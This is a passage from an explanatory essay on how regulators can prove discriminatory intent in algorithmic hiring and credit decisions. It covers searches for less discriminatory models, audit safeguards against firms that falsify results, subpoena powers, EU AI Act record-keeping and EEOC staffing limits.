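Rejecting model C is weak evidence of motive, because it makes 84 more mistakes than model A and an employer may reasonably care about that. Model B makes only four more than model A, and could easily make fewer on another 2,000 recruits. If the head of recruitment had this table, model B cost no more to run, and he kept model A without giving a reason, the most natural explanation is that he preferred model A's effect on older applicants.

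The inference depends on all of those conditions. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts it when the alternative has no drawbacks, but says that rejecting an alternative does not show intent if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably disputed. The courier firm would point to the four extra mistakes. The agency could best respond by testing both models on new recruits, which would show whether model A had a real advantage.

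*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2025) argues that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative will work and that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. A model that looks fairer on last year's applicants may not be fairer on next year's. The paper also finds mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for an alternative, but describes those limits as formally weak. They may therefore excuse a firm for missing the best possible model, but they do little to support a claim that searching was impossible.

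An employer accused of race discrimination could argue that it avoided model B because switching models to change the racial balance might itself be unlawful. The courier firm could not make this argument under federal law, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also leaves age discrimination aside.

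A firm that never searched for a less discriminatory model has rejected none, and can truthfully say that it knew of none. Black and colleagues would require a firm that defends a model with discriminatory effects to show that it made a reasonable search before using it. They also want new regulation to require firms to search for less discriminatory models and adopt those they find. Such a duty would create a record of candidate models from which an agency could infer a motive, though a failure to search would not itself prove prejudice.

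A firm would also need to know when it could stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) connects this problem to the good-faith effort that regulators have at times expected. If a firm has trained 100 models that differ only in their random starting points, the next one is as likely as any of them to have the smallest gap, so its chance of beating them all is 1 in 101. Training more such models would probably reduce the gap very little, though dropping the school-leaving year from the inputs might still reduce it a lot.

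### Safeguards for audits

A firm may show auditors a cleaner system than the one it uses, or pick whichever of several equally accurate models suits its purposes. Most existing rules do little about either. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards in ten fields, including hiring, credit and insurance, along with 11 court rulings. The rules in every field required some documentation. In most fields, a regulator or court could test a model or ask for its code and training data, at least in some cases. No field required a firm to file its plan for choosing a model before choosing one.

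A plan filed in advance would state which kinds of model the firm will try, on what data, and how it will choose among them. An agency could later check whether the model in use came from that process, and any departure would be the kind of evidence of intent that courts consider under *Arlington Heights*. Drug companies already file their statistical plans before trials. Chou and colleagues think filing would work well for a single analysis, such as DNA evidence in a criminal case, but less well for a product that changes constantly. For those products they recommend keeping dated versions, so that an investigator can examine the model that made a disputed decision.

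A useful frozen version would include the prompt, the cut-off and the settings as well as the model. The firm could also give the regulator a fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The regulator would see the files only if a dispute arose, and could then use the fingerprint to check that the firm had not changed them. Keeping a frozen version is harder for a firm that rents a language model, because the vendor may update or retire it. The firm would need a contract that obliges the vendor to keep the old version available.

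Retained logs show which version of the system scored each applicant. For the 52-year-old man, the agency would want the application as the system received it, the version that scored it, the score, the outcome and any changes staff made afterwards. Without these records, it would have to reconstruct his case from memory and a form letter.

Unannounced tests check whether the firm uses the frozen version on real applicants. An agency can send realistic applications through the ordinary website at ordinary times and compare the results with those of a declared audit. If two groups pass at 27 and 30 per cent in the declared audit, but at 12 and 30 per cent when comparable applications go through the website, the firm has to explain the difference. An innocent update might account for it, and the version history would show whether there had been one.

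*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to hide which test cases an auditor is using, even when the firm knows about the audit. The firm and the auditor agree on a large set of test cases, perhaps 2,000. The firm runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic summary of the results, which stops it from changing them later. The auditor then picks 400 cases at random and retrieves only those results with an encrypted request, which the firm's computer can answer without learning which cases were chosen. The auditor learns nothing about the other 1,600, which protects the firm's secrets.

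The firm therefore cannot falsify only the answers that matter. It would have to falsify many more, which makes it easier to catch. The auditor includes some cases whose true results she already knows, for instance from earlier queries to the public website. If she includes 20 and the firm cannot recognise them, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − s)²⁰, where s is the share of answers it has falsified. That chance is 64 per cent if the firm falsifies 5 per cent of its answers and 88 per cent if it falsifies 10 per cent.

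Godinot and colleagues calculated, using data on credit-card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, that their method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It worked badly when one group was a small part of the test set. In the hate-speech data, the smallest group was about 8 per cent of cases, and detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known answers. An auditor should therefore include similar numbers from each group. The method also needs a regulator with the power to impose it. The method measures only what a system does, but a firm that falsified its answers would give the agency evidence of concealment, which is closer to proof of intent than any pass rate.

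### Powers to obtain the records

The EEOC can demand documents and testimony by subpoena and ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. In age cases it can investigate without a complaint. The law firm Littler (2026), which represents employers, counted at least a dozen lawsuits to enforce subpoenas in the year to September 2026. That number does not show whether most employers cooperate or whether the agency seldom presses them.

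The subpoena power also covers vendors. The supermarket chain Kroger screened applicants with a personality test made by the software firm Kronos, and a woman with hearing and speech impairments complained after Kroger rejected her. Kronos resisted the EEOC's demand for its test materials. In 2010 a federal appeals court gave the agency wider access than the trial judge had allowed and told the judge to reconsider the confidentiality terms. Trade secrecy therefore tends to delay an American agency and restrict what it can publish, but seldom stops it from seeing the material.

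State attorneys general can also demand documents, and Massachusetts obtained a detailed picture of Earnest's lending models without a trial. The Texas AI law gives its attorney general a narrower starting point, mostly high-level descriptions of a system's purpose, data and outputs, although he can also ask for other documents that are reasonably necessary. He has to prove intent, and the power to ask for those other documents matters most for that because a high-level description is unlikely to include the prompt.

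Whistleblowers can tell an agency which records to request. William Evans at St George's could have directed a regulator to the program in 1984, two years before Collier saw it. Federal discrimination laws forbid employers to punish staff who oppose discrimination. A 2016 federal law also protects people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. It would protect an engineer at the courier firm's vendor who confidentially showed the EEOC the email of 1 March and the change that followed.

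The EU's AI Act instead requires the records before anyone complains. Its rules for high-risk systems cover software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Those systems must log events automatically, and vendors and operators must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Vendors must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Supervisory authorities can see the documentation and the training and test data, and can demand source code if other methods have failed. Public bodies that protect equality can ask for documentation and, if that is not enough, request a technical test. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules for these uses until 2 December 2027.

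Six months is a short time to keep logs that might be needed to prove intent. The applicants in the iTutorGroup settlement were rejected in March and April 2020, but the EEOC did not sue until May 2022. The Act's list does not mention private renting, although a tenant score based on credit history might qualify as credit scoring. The landlord who used addresses to exclude an ethnic group might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep any logs. American employers generally have to keep job applications for one year, and longer if someone files a complaint.

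### Too few staff and too little data

An agency can have the power to obtain records but rarely use it. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year. Littler counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits over the substance of discrimination in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly one for every 900 complaints, and sees a general trend towards fewer such lawsuits. The agency resolves many complaints without suing, but an investigation that needs a statistician, an engineer and several rounds of subpoenas has to compete with hundreds of simpler ones. This favours simpler cases, like the one against iTutorGroup.

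The agency also has to decide which firms to look at, and it has used annual workforce reports to set priorities and inform some investigations. Private employers with at least 100 staff have had to file these reports since 1966. Andrea Lucas defended the proposal to end them by arguing that they may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners and civil-rights groups replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

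Both arguments concern race and sex. The reports would not have helped with the courier firm, because they do not record age and they count the people a firm employs, not those it rejects. St George's had a fairly good record on the people it admitted, even while it was discriminating in its rejections.

If nobody has recorded a trait, an agency must estimate it, and errors in the estimates make the gap between groups look smaller. If the agency put one in ten of the courier firm's applicants in the wrong age group, it would measure pass rates of 13.8 and 28.2 per cent, a ratio of 0.49 instead of the true 0.40. That would still justify an investigation. But if the true rates were 18 and 24 per cent, a ratio of 0.75, and the agency put one in five people in the wrong group, it would measure 19.2 and 22.8 per cent. The ratio would then be 0.84, and an investigator who relied on the four-fifths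 guideline would probably close the case.
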